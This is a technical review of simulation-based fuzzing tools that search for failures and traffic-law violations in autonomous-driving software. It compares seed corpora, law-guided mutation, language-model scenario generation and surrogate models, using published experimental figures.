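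| Driving software | DriveFuzz | DriveFuzz with corpus | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 32 failures, 393 s per run | 35 failures, 280 s | 38 failures, 278 s |
| Basic Agent | 34 failures, 233 s | 75 failures, 63 s | 90 failures, 64 s |
| Behavior Agent | 62 failures, 247 s | 65 failures, 73 s | 120 failures, 44 s |
| LAV | 23 failures, 625 s | 33 failures, 297 s | 55 failures, 231 s |
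| NEAT | 15 failures, 1,359 s | 22 failures, 731 s | 22 failures, 559 s |
| TransFuser | 33 failures, 384 s | 84 failures, 169 s | 85 failures, 170 s |

On average over the six systems, ScenarioFuzz took 60.3 percent less time per run than DriveFuzz and found 103 percent more failures. The corpus alone cut the time by an average of 54 percent and raised the number of failures by an average of 63 percent, so it accounts for nearly all of the time saved and more than half of the extra failures.

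Results varied widely among the six systems. On Autoware, the only one that companies use in real vehicles, the complete fuzzer found just 19 percent more failures. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to Autoware's trouble with CARLA's traffic lights, which causes many red-light violations on DriveFuzz's routes across town. The times exclude the 5 to 25 seconds needed to set up each scene, which adds proportionately more to a short run than to a long one.

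### Fewer failures per run

More failures could mean that the map seeds are more dangerous, or simply that the fuzzer gets through more of them. Wang and colleagues also published the number of runs, which makes it possible to calculate how often a run ended in failure:

| Driving software | DriveFuzz | DriveFuzz with corpus | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 52% of 61 runs | 45% of 78 | 53% of 72 |
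| Basic Agent | 36% of 95 | 22% of 344 | 30% of 298 |
| Behavior Agent | 62% of 100 | 21% of 303 | 35% of 346 |
| LAV | 58% of 40 | 44% of 75 | 63% of 88 |
| NEAT | 43% of 35 | 33% of 66 | 29% of 76 |
| TransFuser | 57% of 58 | 64% of 132 | 75% of 113 |

With the corpus alone, runs on five of the six systems were less likely to fail than with DriveFuzz's own seeds. Basic Agent failed in 34 of 95 runs (36%) with DriveFuzz's seeds and in 75 of 344 (22%) with the map seeds. The number of failures more than doubled because there were 3.6 times as many runs.

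This is to be expected with shorter routes, because a car that drives for four minutes passes more junctions and traffic lights than one that drives for one minute, and so has more opportunities to fail. Failures per hour of driving are a fairer measure, and the corpus raised that rate on all six systems. It rose from 5.5 to 12.4 on Basic Agent and from 5.3 to 13.5 on TransFuser, but only from 9.0 to 10.6 on Behavior Agent, where three times as many runs produced only three more failures.

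So the map seeds help mainly by cutting out uneventful driving. The car drives through a place where paths cross and then stops, which leaves the fuzzer time for another attempt. The seeds contain no information about where the software is weak. Limiting the length of DriveFuzz's random routes might have achieved part of the same gain, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The complete ScenarioFuzz produced a higher share of failing runs than the corpus alone on every system except NEAT. We can't tell from this comparison whether the two-stage mutation or the neural network caused the increase, because the complete version adds both.

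### When both fuzzers get the same seeds

If much of ScenarioFuzz's lead comes from its seeds, the lead should shrink when DriveFuzz gets equally good ones. Yang and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check because they gave the fuzzers the same starting scenarios and oracles. They counted a violation only once if it recurred nearby within a few seconds.

| Driving software | DriveFuzz | ScenarioFuzz | Difference |
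|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 63 | 73.25 | 16% |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 55 | 62.75 | 14% |
| Autoware | 23 | 36 | 57% |

On Wang and colleagues' three end-to-end drivers, ScenarioFuzz had led by 47 to 158 percent. The two experiments used different drivers, so they aren't directly comparable, but the much smaller lead fits the idea that seeds account for much of the original result. On Autoware, the lead grew, but Yang and colleagues had switched off the red-light check there, which removed the violations DriveFuzz finds most easily.

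The choice of seeds can even reverse which tool finds more violations. On InterFuser in Town05, a CARLA map with multi-lane roads, ScenarioFuzz found 70 violations and DriveFuzz found 62 from one set of 100 seeds. From another set, which Yang and colleagues generated the same way, ScenarioFuzz found 61 and DriveFuzz found 64. But with only one search per set, chance could easily produce a reversal that small.

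ScenarioFuzz can change the ego vehicle's route, an advantage that doesn't depend on its starting seeds. In the InterFuser tests on Town05, its routes covered 36 percent of the map's waypoints, compared with 20 percent for DriveFuzz. On the smaller Town01, the figures were 95 and 73 percent.

### From a toy town to a city

CARLA's towns are small. Yang and colleagues count 12 T-junctions in Town01, and 9 T-junctions and 13 crossroads in Town05. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (2022) reports 5,131 T-junctions and 1,379 crossroads for Berlin, counting only those that matched its standard types. Four simulators working in parallel would need 47 days to do nine runs at each of these 6,510 junctions, assuming 278 seconds per run, the average for ScenarioFuzz on Autoware.

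Many of those junctions are nearly identical for the driving software, so a tester could drop the duplicates. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) does this by generating a compact map with as many different junction structures as possible, each included only once. The method is designed for testing the planner. It could discard places where perception would fail, because two junctions with the same lanes may look quite different in camera images.

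### What the map rules out

Restricting the search to sensible paths through single places also removes some scenarios that expose real faults. Kim and colleagues' list of DriveFuzz's discoveries contains at least five that a map corpus would make harder or impossible to find:

| Fault | Why map seeds may miss it |
|---|---|
| Autoware loses its position under a bridge that it has already driven over | The route has to cross an interchange and come back underneath |
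| Autoware keeps moving after reaching its destination | The car needs a long approach to build up speed |
| Autoware plans an impossible path if no road reaches the destination | The corpus contains only feasible paths |
| Autoware plans an impossible path if the destination faces the wrong way for its lane | The corpus takes directions from the lanes |
| Behavior Agent stops for good because of a vehicle on the pavement | The corpus places vehicles on the road |

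Autoware's developers confirmed the first four. Two of them come from the kind of input that Wang and colleagues regard as meaningless, but a passenger could cause either by entering a bad destination. The losses are hard to quantify, because you can't tell from the number of failures in a search which faults caused them. ScenarioFuzz did find faults of its own. Wang and colleagues count 58 in the six systems, including LiDAR detection that overlooks children and people lying on the road.

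Any errors in the map also end up in the corpus, so a crawler would include CARLA's dead end with the gas tanks as a feasible path. Yang and colleagues had to leave Town05 out of their Autoware tests because a faulty road network in one of its map files could stop Autoware from changing lanes or finding a route.

A map crawler misses temporary obstacles because they aren't on the map. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs 15-second scenarios from dashcam videos, including drives through roadworks. In one scenario from Charlotte, a boom lift blocks the lane, and the car has to move briefly into the oncoming lane to pass it. One rule-based planner stalled behind the cones, while two others moved into the wrong lane. The reconstructed scenarios don't include the state of the traffic lights, however.

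### Seeds from descriptions, crashes and old failures

The best evidence that seeds themselves matter comes from an experiment that changed only the seeds. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) introduces TrafficComposer, a program that builds a scenario from a written description and a reference image. A language model extracts the weather, the road and the actors' behaviour from the text, while vision models find the vehicles and lanes in the image. The experiment ran existing fuzzers with three sets of seeds: their original seeds, scenarios from TrafficComposer, and scenarios from TARGET, an earlier program that uses only text. DriveFuzz tested five driving systems, and another fuzzer, LawBreaker, tested Apollo. The table shows the average number of failures in six hours, over ten repeats.

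| Driving software | Original seeds | Seeds from text | Seeds from text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 22.1 | 21.8 | 39.1 |
| Autoware | 19.2 | 20.9 | 41.6 |
| MMFN | 22.6 | 25.2 | 43.8 |
| TransFuser | 20.9 | 20.1 | 45.1 |
| Roach | 23.7 | 28.3 | 48.3 |
| Behavior Agent | 36.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |

TrafficComposer's seeds led to 53 to 117 percent more failures than the original seeds, and the first failure came 28 to 58 percent sooner. Differences this large over ten repeats are unlikely to be due to chance. The text-only seeds helped little or not at all, although they also depict recognisable traffic situations, apparently because cars end up in the wrong lanes. Text describes what road users do but is often vague about where they are, and TARGET reproduced only 74 percent of the scenario details correctly, compared with 97 percent for TrafficComposer.

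Seeds that fail before the fuzzer changes them may explain part of the gain, but they can't explain all of it. Of TrafficComposer's 120 scenarios, 37 caused a failure in at least one of the six systems without any mutation. Apollo failed in only seven of them, though, and the fuzzer still found 77 percent more failures.

Accident records are another source of situations known to be dangerous. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses a language model to turn accident reports into 33 seeds, then expands them by mutation and recombination into 4,373 valid scenarios. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) starts from US records of crashes involving automated vehicles, on the grounds that these include failures that fixed templates miss. It tests a simple driving rule, though, so it is not yet clear how well such seeds work on a full driving stack.

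Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, tested Apollo by reconstructing typical situations from a Chinese database of road accidents and searching the parameters of each. The search found 97 percent of the crash scenarios and 92 percent of the near-crashes. Calculating these percentages requires knowing how many dangerous scenarios there are, which is only possible in a small search space. They therefore measure how thoroughly the search covered known types of accident, not how well it would find unknown ones.

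A plausible starting scenario is usually harmless until something changes it. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a planner that reacts to other traffic failed in 1 percent of the unedited starting scenarios and in 8 percent of the versions in which another vehicle acted as an attacker.

Car makers often can't make such changes to their own recordings. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of AutoFuzz, a fuzzer that mutates scenarios within the rules of the simulator's programming interface. But many of their company's scenarios are based on driving logs that their tools can't fully search or modify, so a fuzzer can replay the logs but not move the other cars.

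Failures from earlier fuzzing don't have this problem, because the fuzzer has saved every parameter. Cao and colleagues drew 30 seeds from the 169 failing DriveFuzz runs they had recorded on Autoware. A random draw would have contained about four collisions and 27 red-light violations, so they deliberately picked more of the rare types and got 12 collisions and 18 red-light violations. Without that correction, a fuzzer that starts from its own past failures would mostly keep reproducing the most common type.

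## Let traffic rules, geometry and language models choose the mutations

A good seed puts the car where something could go wrong, but the fuzzer still has to mutate the seed, and most mutations don't help find a failure. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) notes that randomly mutating arbitrary features produces nonsensical scenarios, so its fuzzer, AutoFuzz, follows a grammar. A fuzzer can use knowledge of roads, traffic and law to rule out such scenarios and to identify which of the others bring the software closer to a failure.

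This knowledge is most useful where ordinary feedback gives no signal. A car that runs a red light on an empty road never comes near anything and may drive smoothly, so neither AV-Fuzzer's safety potential nor DriveFuzz's driving score would give any warning. A fuzzer that encodes the rule can measure how close the car came to breaking it.

### Actors that can change completely

Most genetic fuzzers breed whole scenarios. AV-Fuzzer's crossover, for instance, moves a car and all its manoeuvres from one scenario to another. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) breeds individual actors instead. Each actor has nine genes: an identification number, a start, a destination, a length, a width, a height, a speed, a type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian), and whether it moves at all. A scenario is a group of actors that breed only with each other. Crossover swaps some of the genes of two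 actors, so a new car can start where one parent started and head for the other parent's destination.

Swapping single properties between actors easily produces unrealistic ones. If a pedestrian who runs at 10 km/h is given a car's speed of 50 km/h, scenoRITA replaces it with a new value drawn from between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h. Its limits on size and speed come from US health statistics and road regulations. It finds paths with the same kind of route-finding algorithm as the driving software. If no lawful route connects an actor's new start and destination, scenoRITA draws new points until one does.

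An invented junction shows how much the path rule removes. Two roads, each seven metres wide with one lane in each direction, cross in the middle of a square with sides of 100 metres. Suppose a fuzzer mutates a car's start and destination as plain coordinates within the square:

| Condition | Share of mutants that meet it and those above |
|---|---|
| The start is in a lane, outside the junction itself | 13% |
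| The destination is too | 1.7% |
| A lawful route leads from the start to the destination | 0.4% |

The last step removes three quarters of the remaining mutants. A car approaching the junction can reach three of the four lanes that lead away from it (leaving out U-turns) or a point further along its own lane. A car that has already passed the junction can only continue along its lane. Overall, a car can drive from the first point to the second in one pair out of four. So only about one mutant in 240 describes ordinary traffic. If the fuzzer instead picks a point in a lane and then a destination the car can reach from there, every mutant does.

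The saving in simulator time is smaller than that, because a fuzzer can reject coordinates before it starts a run, as DriveFuzz does. But a check only for buildings and overlapping cars would miss many of the meaningless mutants.

### Valid inputs or better guidance?

An earlier version of the work, *scenoRITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021), lets us estimate how much guidance adds once every scenario is valid. It compared three ways of generating scenarios for Apollo 6.0 under the same validity rules: drawing actors at random, breeding scenarios by swapping whole actors, and breeding the actors' individual properties. Each method ran five times for 12 hours on each of three Californian maps. Besides collisions, the oracles flagged speeding, straddling two lanes for more than five seconds, and accelerating or braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. A clustering program then removed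 duplicates. The table gives averages for the three maps together.

| | Random | Whole actors swapped | Single properties changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,225 | 1,258 | 1,368 |
| Distinct failures | 826 | 831 | 1,026 |
| Distinct collisions | 264 | 246 | 386 |
| Other distinct failures | 562 | 585 | 640 |

Random generation found 81 percent as many distinct failures as the best version, so guidance increased the number by about a quarter. Recombining whole actors added almost nothing. Guidance helped only when the search could build new actors from the properties of old ones. Every version used the validity rules, so the experiment didn't measure how much those rules contribute.

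Most of that gain is in collisions. Almanee and colleagues suggest that this is because the collision score depends directly on what an actor does, while the scores for speeding and hard braking measure only the ego vehicle. Another possible explanation is that the search partly bred actors that ram the ego vehicle, because the collision oracle counted every contact, even when another car hit Apollo from behind. The 2023 version ignores rear-end hits on Apollo and collisions with an actor that is crossing a lane boundary. With that rule, on Apollo 7.0, the fuzzer found 62 distinct collisions in 240 hours of searching, compared with 386 in 36 hours before. The driving software and several settings had also changed, so the new oracle may not explain the whole drop.

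### A lead of 1,146 to 7

Huai and colleagues ran scenoRITA on four maps, and AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz on one map each. They report that scenoRITA found 431 distinct failures in Apollo 7.0 on AV-Fuzzer's map, compared with 7 for AV-Fuzzer, and 305 on AutoFuzz's map, compared with 37 for AutoFuzz. Across all four maps, scenoRITA found 1,146.

We can learn little about the genes even from these figures. Technical problems limited each AutoFuzz search to an hour, so it found its 37 failures in five hours in total, while scenoRITA found its 305 in sixty. AutoFuzz found more per hour, although new failures are easiest to find at the start of a search. AV-Fuzzer had the full 12 hours, and in one of its searches 190 of the 570 runs ended in a collision. In every case, the other car either hit Apollo from behind or caused the collision by changing lanes recklessly, and scenoRITA's oracle counts neither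 kind.

ScenoRITA and AV-Fuzzer also used different simulators. AV-Fuzzer ran in LGSVL, while ScenoRITA ran in Apollo's own simplified simulator, in which perception is perfect and the car follows its planned path exactly. ScenoRITA therefore tests only Apollo's prediction and planning, but it can run many scenarios in parallel and completed nine times as many per hour as AV-Fuzzer.

### Traffic that stays near the car

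A lawful path doesn't help if the actor never meets the ego vehicle. Huai and colleagues observe that on large maps, scenoRITA's actors may evolve for many generations before they come near the ego vehicle.

*TM-fuzzer* (Lin, Chen and Xi, 2024) avoids this by managing the traffic while the simulation runs. It manipulates the vehicles near the ego vehicle throughout the drive, so the ego vehicle can't leave traffic behind as it does on DriveFuzz's long routes. It also groups runs by the paths the vehicles took, to favour scenarios unlike earlier ones. Several of the faults that Lin and colleagues list appear only in dense traffic. In a traffic jam, the driving software plans a route that can't reach the destination, or moves into the oncoming lane. In other complex situations, it drives so cautiously that it never leaves a roundabout.

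Yang and colleagues' comparison on InterFuser partly supports the idea. TM-fuzzer found more scenarios combining a lane departure with a collision than DriveFuzz did, but no more than ScenarioFuzz. *SimADFuzz* has the same aim but works between runs, with mutations that use distance to make vehicles interact more.

### From a traffic law to a number

Traffic laws already define many driving errors, but a fuzzer can't search for violations of a law written in ordinary language. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) therefore translates the laws into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. It uses variables defined from the driver's perspective, such as "traffic light ahead", so that one formula works at any junction on any map.

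China's rule on red lights prohibits vehicles from passing but lets them turn right if they don't hinder anyone. The first part becomes:

always [ (red light ahead AND (stop line OR junction within 2 m) AND NOT turning right) → eventually, within 3 time steps, speed < 0.5 km/h ]

Whenever a car that isn't turning right comes within the formula's set distance of a red light, it must nearly stop within three time steps. The law doesn't specify any of these numbers, so whoever writes the formula has to choose them.

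The fuzzer looks for runs that satisfy the opposite: at some moment the conditions hold, and the speed stays at 0.5 km/h or more for all of the next three steps. To measure how close a run came, it replaces each comparison with a difference, here the speed minus 0.5. "And" and "always" take the lowest of their values, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. A result of zero or more means that the car broke the law. Three invented runs, in which a car has just come within two metres of the line on red, show the effect:

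| Run | Speed now and at the next three steps (km/h) | Lowest speed minus 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 0, 0 | −0.5 | Stops early |
| B | 12, 7, 3, 0.2 | −0.3 | Stops just in time |
| C | 14, 9, 5, 2 | +1.5 | Breaks the law |

The fuzzer would sensibly mutate B rather than A, but the signal is weak. Speed can't fall below zero, so every car that stops at the line scores between −0.5 and 0, and a car that stops only at the last step scores the same as one that has been standing for a while. A speed limit gives much better guidance. With a limit of 80 km/h, a car that reaches 50 scores −30 and one that reaches 78 scores −2.

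Sun and colleagues also use the formula to search for different failures. The "or" in the red-light rule gives two ways to break it, one at a stop line and one at a junction. Splitting all the testable laws like this yields 82 ways to break them. For each way not yet found, the fuzzer keeps the scenario that came closest. Once a run breaks a law in one of these ways, the fuzzer stops rewarding that violation, so an easy one can't dominate the search as red-light violations did in DriveFuzz's runs on Autoware.

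Of the 24 Chinese traffic laws they tested, Apollo broke 14. The experiments used versions 5.0 and 6.0 in LGSVL with perfect perception, and 173 of the generated tests also ended in accidents. To see what the score contributes, Sun and colleagues compared it with random generation in three situations. Every search had 420 runs, and they ran each method four times. The figures are the average number of ways, out of 82, in which Apollo broke the law:

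| Situation | Apollo 6.0, guided | Apollo 6.0, random | Apollo 5.0, guided | Apollo 5.0, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with traffic lights | 25 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow and parked vehicles | 25 | 20.25 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
| Junction with two-way traffic | 23.5 | 18.75 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

The guided search found 3 to 25 percent more failures than random search in every comparison. As with scenoRITA, random variation within sensible limits found most of the failures. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because there were only four searches per cell and the random results ranged from 14 to 26.

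### Guidance by area

*VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses more information than the car's speed at the line. It links each law to the parts of the road where the car would break it, then changes the traffic to leave the car less room to drive legally.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, adopt this idea in their fuzzer, SLaFE, and give the calculation. Let R_D be the area the ego vehicle can reach from its current position and speed, and R_T the area where it would break the law. The score is the illegal share of the reachable area:

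score = |R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

Suppose the light is red and the car can reach 60 square metres of road, 15 of them beyond the stop line. The score is the illegal share of the reachable road, 15/60 = 0.25. The fuzzer divides the surroundings into a grid of nine cells with the car in the middle, finds the cell with the most legal space and puts another vehicle there. If that vehicle blocks 20 square metres of legal road, the score rises to 15/40 = 0.375. If a vehicle blocks the illegal area, the fuzzer changes that vehicle's behaviour to clear the way.

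Unlike the speed formula, this score can distinguish two cars that both stop properly, because it measures what each could have done. But it rewards scenarios that leave the car fewer legal choices. At a score of 1, every place the car can reach is illegal, so the software can hardly be blamed for the violation.

On a benchmark of 42 cases where Apollo broke real traffic laws, VioHawk reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many as existing tools did in the same time. It also found 17 new violations, nine in Apollo 7.0 and eight in Apollo 8.0.

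### Language models that translate the law

Someone has to write LawBreaker's formulas and VioHawk's areas by hand for each law. SLaFE, by Liu and colleagues, uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead. The model first turns the text of a law into a description of the moment of violation, including who is involved, what each is doing and what the ego vehicle does wrong. Given further prompts, it extracts five items from the description: the car's intention, the place, the state of the other road users, the car's position relative to a landmark such as a crossing, and the map features required. SLaFE builds its seeds from these items and uses them to locate the illegal area. The mutations then follow the area calculation, without using the language model.

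The model did better when the task was split into small questions. It got seven of ten laws right when a single prompt took it from law to items, and all ten with a separate description and one prompt per item. It was weakest where a law leaves out information, which it sometimes filled in with irrelevant road users or wrong states. *TARGET*, whose text-based seeds did little for DriveFuzz, also generates scenarios from traffic rules and checks its language model's output to limit such invented details.

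SLaFE, by Liu and colleagues, uses a form of cooperative evolution in which each traffic law has its own population of complete scenarios, and laws that need similar scenes form a group. After every run, SLaFE also scores the scenario against the other laws in its group and passes it on to those for which it looks promising. In cooperative evolution, each population usually holds only one part of a solution, such as the cars or the weather, and the algorithm combines the parts for testing.

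They tested this on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL with three Chinese and seven US rules, giving every method seeds matched to the laws and three CPU hours:

| Fuzzer | Laws broken, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 |
| DriveFuzz | 0 |
| AutoFuzz | 1 |
| LawBreaker | 2 |
| ABLE, another law-based fuzzer | 3 |
| VioHawk | 9 |
| SLaFE without exchange between laws | 9 |
| SLaFE | 10 |

This is the best evidence that knowledge can determine whether a fuzzer finds a failure at all. Good seeds weren't enough for AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, because neither steers its mutations towards breaking rules such as the ban on parking within 20 feet of a crossing.

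Without the exchange of scenarios, SLaFE needed 8.6 minutes per law on average, about the same as VioHawk's 9.0, while the complete version needed 5.1. So the exchange accounts for nearly all of the speed-up, and the language model saved manual work but not search time. The exchange also explains how SLaFE found a violation of the tenth law, which forbids passing a vehicle that has stopped at a crossing. When SLaFE searched for that violation alone, it never produced the stopped vehicle, but scenarios evolved for the traffic-light laws already contained one.

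The averages can be compared, but SLaFE's times for individual laws can't, because each counts only the minutes since SLaFE broke the previous law. SLaFE's lead, an average of 5.5 minutes per law instead of 11.7, also comes from only a handful of runs, and Liu and colleagues report just one time per law and method.

### Fuzzing as one agent among several

Language models can also write the scenarios. LeGEND (2024), an early example, uses them to generate scenarios by starting from a general description and working towards exact values. Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) say in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* that such methods made scenarios more realistic but still tend to produce similar ones. They also criticise the usual separation between generating tests and judging the results.

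The CREAD system divides the work among three agents. A fuzzer agent uses a language model to refine a template into a scenario with other vehicles and a disturbance such as fog or darkness. The simulator runs the scenario with and without the disturbance. A validator agent compares the two runs and reports a violation if, for example, the car has a near miss only in the fog. An orchestrator agent reads all the results from a shared store and chooses which kinds of scenario to try next, favouring those that are productive, severe or new.

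Gu and colleagues compared the complete system with two reduced versions, for 50 rounds each:

| Failures per 100 scenarios | Motorway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 52 | 52 |
| Fuzzer and validator, no coordination | 14 | 58 |
| Fuzzer alone | 12 | 38 |

Coordination nearly quadrupled the failures on the motorway but had no effect on the roundabout. Since all three versions use the same language model, the experiment can't show whether the model writes better scenarios than random mutation. The target was also far simpler than Apollo. It was a fixed set of driving rules in HighwayEnv, a lightweight simulator without cameras or LiDAR. The "fog" consists of errors added to the positions and speeds the driver receives.

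### Does knowledge lead only to expected failures?

A fuzzer that follows rules people wrote down may find only the failures those people had in mind. The experiments partly ease this concern, because a traffic law specifies the wrong outcome but not its cause, and some of the causes were surprising. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, Apollo only had to change lanes after a junction to reach its destination, but it planned an odd route and circled for ever. In one of scenoRITA's tests, Apollo predicted that a slow car ahead would veer off the road, kept going at 30 km/h and hit it from behind.

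Using the map also broadened the search. On a map of San Francisco with 91 junctions and 201 traffic lights, scenoRITA's scenarios covered every junction and 177 of the lights, while AV-Fuzzer's stayed on one straight road. The wider coverage revealed places where Apollo stopped and never moved again. Huai and colleagues traced the problem to an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted their correction.

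Covering more places doesn't necessarily reveal more kinds of failure, however, and there is less evidence on kinds. In scenoRITA's ablation, 25 percent of the failures were duplicates when the fuzzer could change single properties and 33 percent when it drew actors at random, so the guided search found somewhat more varied failures. CREAD's coordination raised failures on the motorway from 14 to 52 per 100 scenarios but left the average number of failure types at 3.9.

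The objection is strongest against the validity rules. ScenoRITA makes every vehicle follow the direction of its lane, so it never tests how Apollo responds to a vehicle driving towards it on the wrong side of the road.

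## Predict which scenarios will fail before simulating them

Most scenarios, even lawful and well-placed ones, end safely, and a fuzzer normally has to simulate each one for minutes to determine the outcome. A surrogate model trained on earlier runs can estimate the outcome in a fraction of a second, so the fuzzer can simulate only the scenarios most likely to fail.

Predicting which scenarios will fail is worthwhile because it takes much less time than simulating them. In the AutoFuzz experiments, a run took about 40 seconds, while preparing a generation of 50 scenarios took about ten. Prediction therefore added about 0.2 seconds to each run. On Autoware, where ScenarioFuzz averaged 278 seconds a run, simulating 100 variants of a scenario would take nearly eight hours. If a network scores all 100 and the fuzzer simulates only the three most likely to fail, the simulations take about 14 minutes.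 Collecting training data can also require no extra runs, because every run the fuzzer does is an example with a known result, including the safe runs it would otherwise throw away.

### What a filter saves

The fuzzer first simulates a batch of scenarios and trains a model on the results. It then generates many more candidates than it could simulate, scores them with the model and simulates the highest-scoring ones. It adds the new results to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the cycle.

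Two rates determine how much this saves. Recall, r, is the share of failing candidates that the filter lets through to the simulator. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of safe candidates that it lets through. Suppose 5 percent of candidates fail, so that 1,000 candidates include 50 failing and 950 safe ones. With a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the filter passes 40 failing and 190 safe candidates. The fuzzer finds 40 failures in 230 runs, or one every 5.75 runs. Without the filter, each failure would cost 20 runs. In general, if a share p of the candidates fails,

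runs per failure = 1 + (a/r) × (1 − p)/p.

| Filter | Recall | False-alarm rate | Runs per 1,000 candidates | Failures found | Runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 410 | 30 | 13.7 |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 230 | 40 | 5.75 |
| Strict | 40% | 2% | 39 | 20 | 1.95 |

The strict filter misses more than half of the failures but still uses the least compute per failure found. Missing a failure matters little if the fuzzer can easily generate similar scenarios.

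Training the model can cancel out the saving. If training needs 1,000 extra runs that serve no other purpose, the good filter, which saves 14.25 runs per failure, makes up for them only after about 70 failures. The saving also shrinks when failures are common. If half of all candidates fail, the good filter only reduces the number of runs per failure from 2 to 1.25.

### Pushing a scenario towards failure

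AutoFuzz, the fuzzer from *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses its model to both select and change scenarios. The tester picks a type of situation, such as turning right behind a car that slows down. A grammar derived from CARLA's API lists the scenario's fields and their permitted values. The tester can add constraints, such as limiting one vehicle's target speed to at most half of another's. A genetic algorithm then breeds candidates within these limits.

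For each generation, AutoFuzz trains a small neural network on all earlier runs to predict whether a scenario will end in a violation. It keeps the candidates that the network is most confident will fail. If the confidence for one of these is still low, AutoFuzz calculates the gradient, which shows how the prediction would change with each parameter. Suppose the network gives a scenario a 40 percent chance of failure, and the gradient shows that the chance would rise if the car ahead were slower. AutoFuzz then lowers that car's speed in small steps until the confidence passes 90 percent or the steps run out. It adjusts any step that breaks a constraint so that the scenario is valid again, and it stops if a step would make the scenario too similar to an earlier violation. Researchers use the same gradient technique to make small changes to images that cause a classifier to mislabel them.

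The main experiment tested a camera-based end-to-end driver in four situations with 26 to 47 parameters. Each search had 1,200 runs, the first 500 of which supplied training data, and was repeated six times. AutoFuzz found 10 to 39 percent more distinct violations than the best of four other methods. On Apollo 6.0, with 11 parameters and 240 runs, it found 76 distinct collisions, compared with 51 for the next best method and 16 for AV-Fuzzer.

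The next best method on Apollo also used surrogate models, but they predicted several scores, such as the smallest distance, instead of a single yes or no. AutoFuzz's lead there therefore shows the advantage of one kind of prediction over another. A separate test removed AutoFuzz's components one by one, which better shows how much prediction itself helps. AutoFuzz found fewer violations without the gradient step, and fewer still without the network.

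### A model for each safety requirement

In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) developed SAMOTA, a method for searches with several goals. They tested Pylot, a driving system that contains several neural networks, in CARLA, where each run took five to ten minutes. Pylot had to meet six requirements: stay in the centre of the lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid static objects, obey traffic rules and arrive on time. SAMOTA looks for a violation of each requirement and stops working on that requirement once it finds a violation.

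SAMOTA alternates between a global and a local search. For the global search, it trains three different statistical models for each remaining requirement and combines their predictions of how close a scenario would come to a violation. A genetic algorithm then evolves scenarios over many generations using only these predictions. SAMOTA then simulates up to two scenarios per requirement, at most twelve in all: the one with the best predicted score and the one on which the three models disagree most. For example, predictions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give a disagreement of 0.7. Simulating the scenario with the most disagreement improves the models where they are least reliable.

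The local search starts by sorting the most dangerous scenarios simulated so far into clusters. Near misses at a crossroads might form one cluster and near misses on a foggy bend another. SAMOTA trains a separate model on each cluster, because a single model would average over situations that have little in common. It then searches with each model and simulates the best scenario each search finds.

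In more than 300 hours of experiments, SAMOTA found significantly more violations, and found them faster, than random search and two many-objective algorithms without surrogates. Because SAMOTA extends the same kind of many-objective algorithm, its advantage over those two is evidence that surrogates help.

### Choosing three scenarios out of a hundred

SAMOTA's models take a scenario as a list of numbers, while ScenarioFuzz's network takes a graph built from the points and paths that its map crawler extracted. Each node is a point on the road, with its position relative to the ego vehicle's start and any traffic light, sign or road user there. Each edge is a path between two points, labelled with its length, its direction and the kind of road user that takes it. The input also includes the eight weather settings. A car crossing from the left gives a similar graph at two similar junctions,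 so the network can apply what it has learned at one to the other.

ScenarioFuzz generates 100 mutants of a scenario and uses a network to predict each one's chance of failure. It discards those below 50 percent and simulates the three with the highest chances. It retrains the network after every 1,000 runs, using data from all six driving systems together. In six-hour searches on Autoware, filtering mutants this way led to more failures with either mutation strategy. A network trained on 2,000 runs did about as well as one trained on 1,000, but one trained on 3,000 did much better.

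Wang and colleagues also compared their graph network with a radial basis function network, a simple neural network of the type SAMOTA uses. The correlation between predictions and actual results was 0.30 for the graph network and 0.06 for the simpler one, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. The graph network also had a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.27 versus 0.81). This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run.

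The graph network's developers ran this comparison, and it favours their network in two ways. The simpler network is only one of the three models that SAMOTA combines in its global search. It also predicts a danger score instead of a probability, so the Brier score is a poor measure of it. But the graph network's own Brier score of 0.27 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a predictor would get by giving every scenario a 50 percent chance.

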